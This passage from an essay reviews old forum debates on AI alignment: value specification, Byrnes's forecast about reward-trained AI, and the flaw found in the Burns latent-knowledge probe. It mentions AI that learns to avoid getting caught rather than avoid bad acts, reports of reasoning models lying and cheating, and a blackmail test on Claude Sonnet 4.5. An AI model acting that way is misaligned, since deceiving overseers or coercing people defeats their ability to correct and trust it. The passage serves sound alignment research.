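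Another commenter questioned whether better understanding helps at all. Suppose training favours goals that are simple to describe in terms of what the model already knows, and that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. In a weak model, the right goal might take 100 bits to describe and a wrong one 80. In a stronger model, they might take 30 and 10. Both descriptions are shorter, but the wrong goal is still 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. On this account, GPT-4 is good news only if it narrows the gap in description length between the two goals.

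### What the old texts support

Several of the texts quoted in the dispute assume that a superintelligence would understand people, and none predicts that it would fail to. Bensinger's 2013 essay describes an AI stuck with its programmers' mistakes "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". MIRI's 2017 research agenda makes the same point by noting that people know evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

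The same writers also treated specifying values as a separate difficulty. MIRI's agenda called it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine. In his 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene a "pretty realistic" fictional picture of AI and said the first difficulty was that the broom's goal left out other things Mickey cared about.

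Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* can support either side. He warned in the abstract that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which supports Barnett's side. Soares defended himself in the comments by quoting a different version of the abstract, in which even a machine that understood its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay is the best evidence for Barnett. In it, he says novices think of Friendly AI as forcing an AI to obey, but "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". However, the communication has to succeed during what he calls the AI's childhood, before it is powerful. An AI that only later worked out what people had meant by "happiness" would already have its goals.

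Both sides treated *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* as stronger evidence than it is. In its main example, a man in a wheelchair uses the Outcome Pump to try to move his mother far from the centre of a burning building, and the machine blows up the building with her inside. But the Outcome Pump has no mind and doesn't accept instructions in English, so its failure isn't evidence of what an AI would understand. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the example isn't about AI at all. One LessWrong reviewer found this implausible, and it is hard to see why a story about genies and badly specified wishes would have mattered so much to AI researchers if it weren't about AI.

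These critics failed to foresee that AI would learn to understand instructions before it became too dangerous to instruct. In 2010 someone joked that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said". If that had been true, the two would have happened at about the same time. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early. Even so, these critics didn't expect a superintelligence to misunderstand people, nor did they worry only about motives.

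Researchers also remember the period differently. Rohin Shah recalled that when he joined the field in late 2017, he thought the task was to construct a utility function for an AI, a view he now calls clearly wrong. Christiano remembered expecting AI to predict people's approval long before it became dangerous. Two researchers can't represent a whole forum, but their accounts do show that critics didn't all hold the same view.

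### Could the literal genie come back?

Byrnes agrees with the optimists about the language models of a few years ago but thinks they are wrong about what comes next. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes those models' good behaviour to how they learn. A language model learns to continue human writing, so it picks up ordinary human habits along with its abilities. For example, when people in its training text respond kindly to a request, it becomes more likely to do so too.

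He illustrates this with invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning from text raises this to 0.1 per cent, human feedback to 1 per cent, and training by reward for correct answers to 30 per cent. Learning from text thus doubles the probability about 156 times, human feedback 3.3 times and the reward for correct answers 4.9 times. About 95 per cent of the doublings therefore come from imitating people, and the later training mostly selects among habits the model already has.

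Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that learns much as he thinks brains do, with reward building its behaviour from nothing. Watching someone queue for ice cream would teach it how to get ice cream, but wouldn't make it want to queue. Its motives would come from a reward function in computer code, which runs as written even if its author meant something else. The failures that critics described in the 2000s and 2010s would then return.

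A developer could replace the hand-written code with a scoring model trained on human judgements, as chatbot developers do, but Byrnes thinks this works for chatbots only because the training changes them gently. An AI that learned all its abilities from reward would need much stronger training, and the scoring model couldn't distinguish an AI that avoids doing bad things from one that avoids getting caught.

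Byrnes was forecasting the behavior of a type of AI that nobody had built when he wrote, and he may be wrong about what replaces language models, or whether anything does. But part of the argument also applies to language models. As more of their ability comes from reward for completing tasks and less from human text, there is less reason to expect them to have human habits. Byrnes pointed to users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones. Someone could test this by training copies of one model with increasing amounts of such reward and auditing each copy in unfamiliar situations.

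### A flaw that took a year to establish

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Collin Burns and colleagues, December 2022) proposed a way to find out what a model knows without telling it any right answers. Although it was a formal research paper, alignment researchers discussed it on the forums because it addressed the same problem as ARC's contest, which was how to get honest answers out of an AI when people can't check them.

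The method takes a yes-or-no question and makes two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A small program called a probe reads the model's internal numbers for each statement and gives a probability that the statement is true. Nobody tells the probe which statements really are true. It learns by making this quantity as small as possible:

(*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1)² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

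The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second term stops the probe from assigning 50 per cent to every statement. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were on average 4 per cent more accurate than those the models gave when asked directly.

A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many things other than truth satisfy the formula. Suppose someone adds either "banana" or "shed", chosen at random, to each question. The table compares a probe that detects truth with one that detects only the added word.

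| Question | Added word | Truth probe: *p*(yes), *p*(no) | Word probe: *p*(yes), *p*(no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Rome in Spain? | banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Cairo in Egypt? | shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Lima in Japan? | shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes score zero, the best possible score, on every question, even though the word probe gets half the answers wrong. The same construction works for any property that divides questions into two groups.

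This proves that a bad probe can exist, but not that training will find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When they added random words, the method often learned to detect those words instead. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often learned to detect her opinion. It tended to find whichever property stood out most in the model's internal numbers.

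Forum critics had partly noticed the problem. In its 2021 report, ARC had warned about a reporter that outputs what a person would believe, which is very close to reporting Alice's opinion. Burns discussed this risk in a forum post accompanying his paper. He hoped that a model would contain only a few properties that behave like truth, so that researchers could examine each one. In March 2023 Fabien Roger posted experiments on LessWrong in which quite different probes also classified statements well, so the method hadn't isolated a single representation of truth.

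These doubts were mostly about rivals that resemble truth, such as human opinion. The word "banana" doesn't resemble truth, so a search for truth-like properties wouldn't have found it. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, and a commenter could have written it on the day the paper came out.

### What argument could find, and what needed an experiment

Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard has the same form as Farquhar's objection to Burns. Many different rules fit the training signal, and only one is the rule people want. This objection was right about Burns's probe but too pessimistic about human feedback, since chatbots turned out to learn roughly the concepts people had in mind. Counting the rules that fit the signal could not have distinguished the two cases, because the outcome depended on which rules were easiest for the systems to learn.

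Critics' arguments worked best when a proposal stated exactly what its system would maximise. Nick_Tarleton showed without an experiment that a capped utility function could still favour starting a war, and the word probe's perfect score follows from arithmetic. Critics could also show by argument that a safeguard left some possibility open.

Forum critics did much worse at predicting what a trained system would learn and in what order its abilities would appear. No one could have worked out from first principles that training on 3 million tokens of advice would have as much effect as training on 85 million tokens of practice at similar dilemmas.

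An experiment can also mislead if it resembles the model's training too closely, as the blackmail test did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Argument can help researchers choose what to test. For example, someone who suspects that a probe detects something other than truth can add an irrelevant word to the questions and check whether the probe's answers depend on that word.
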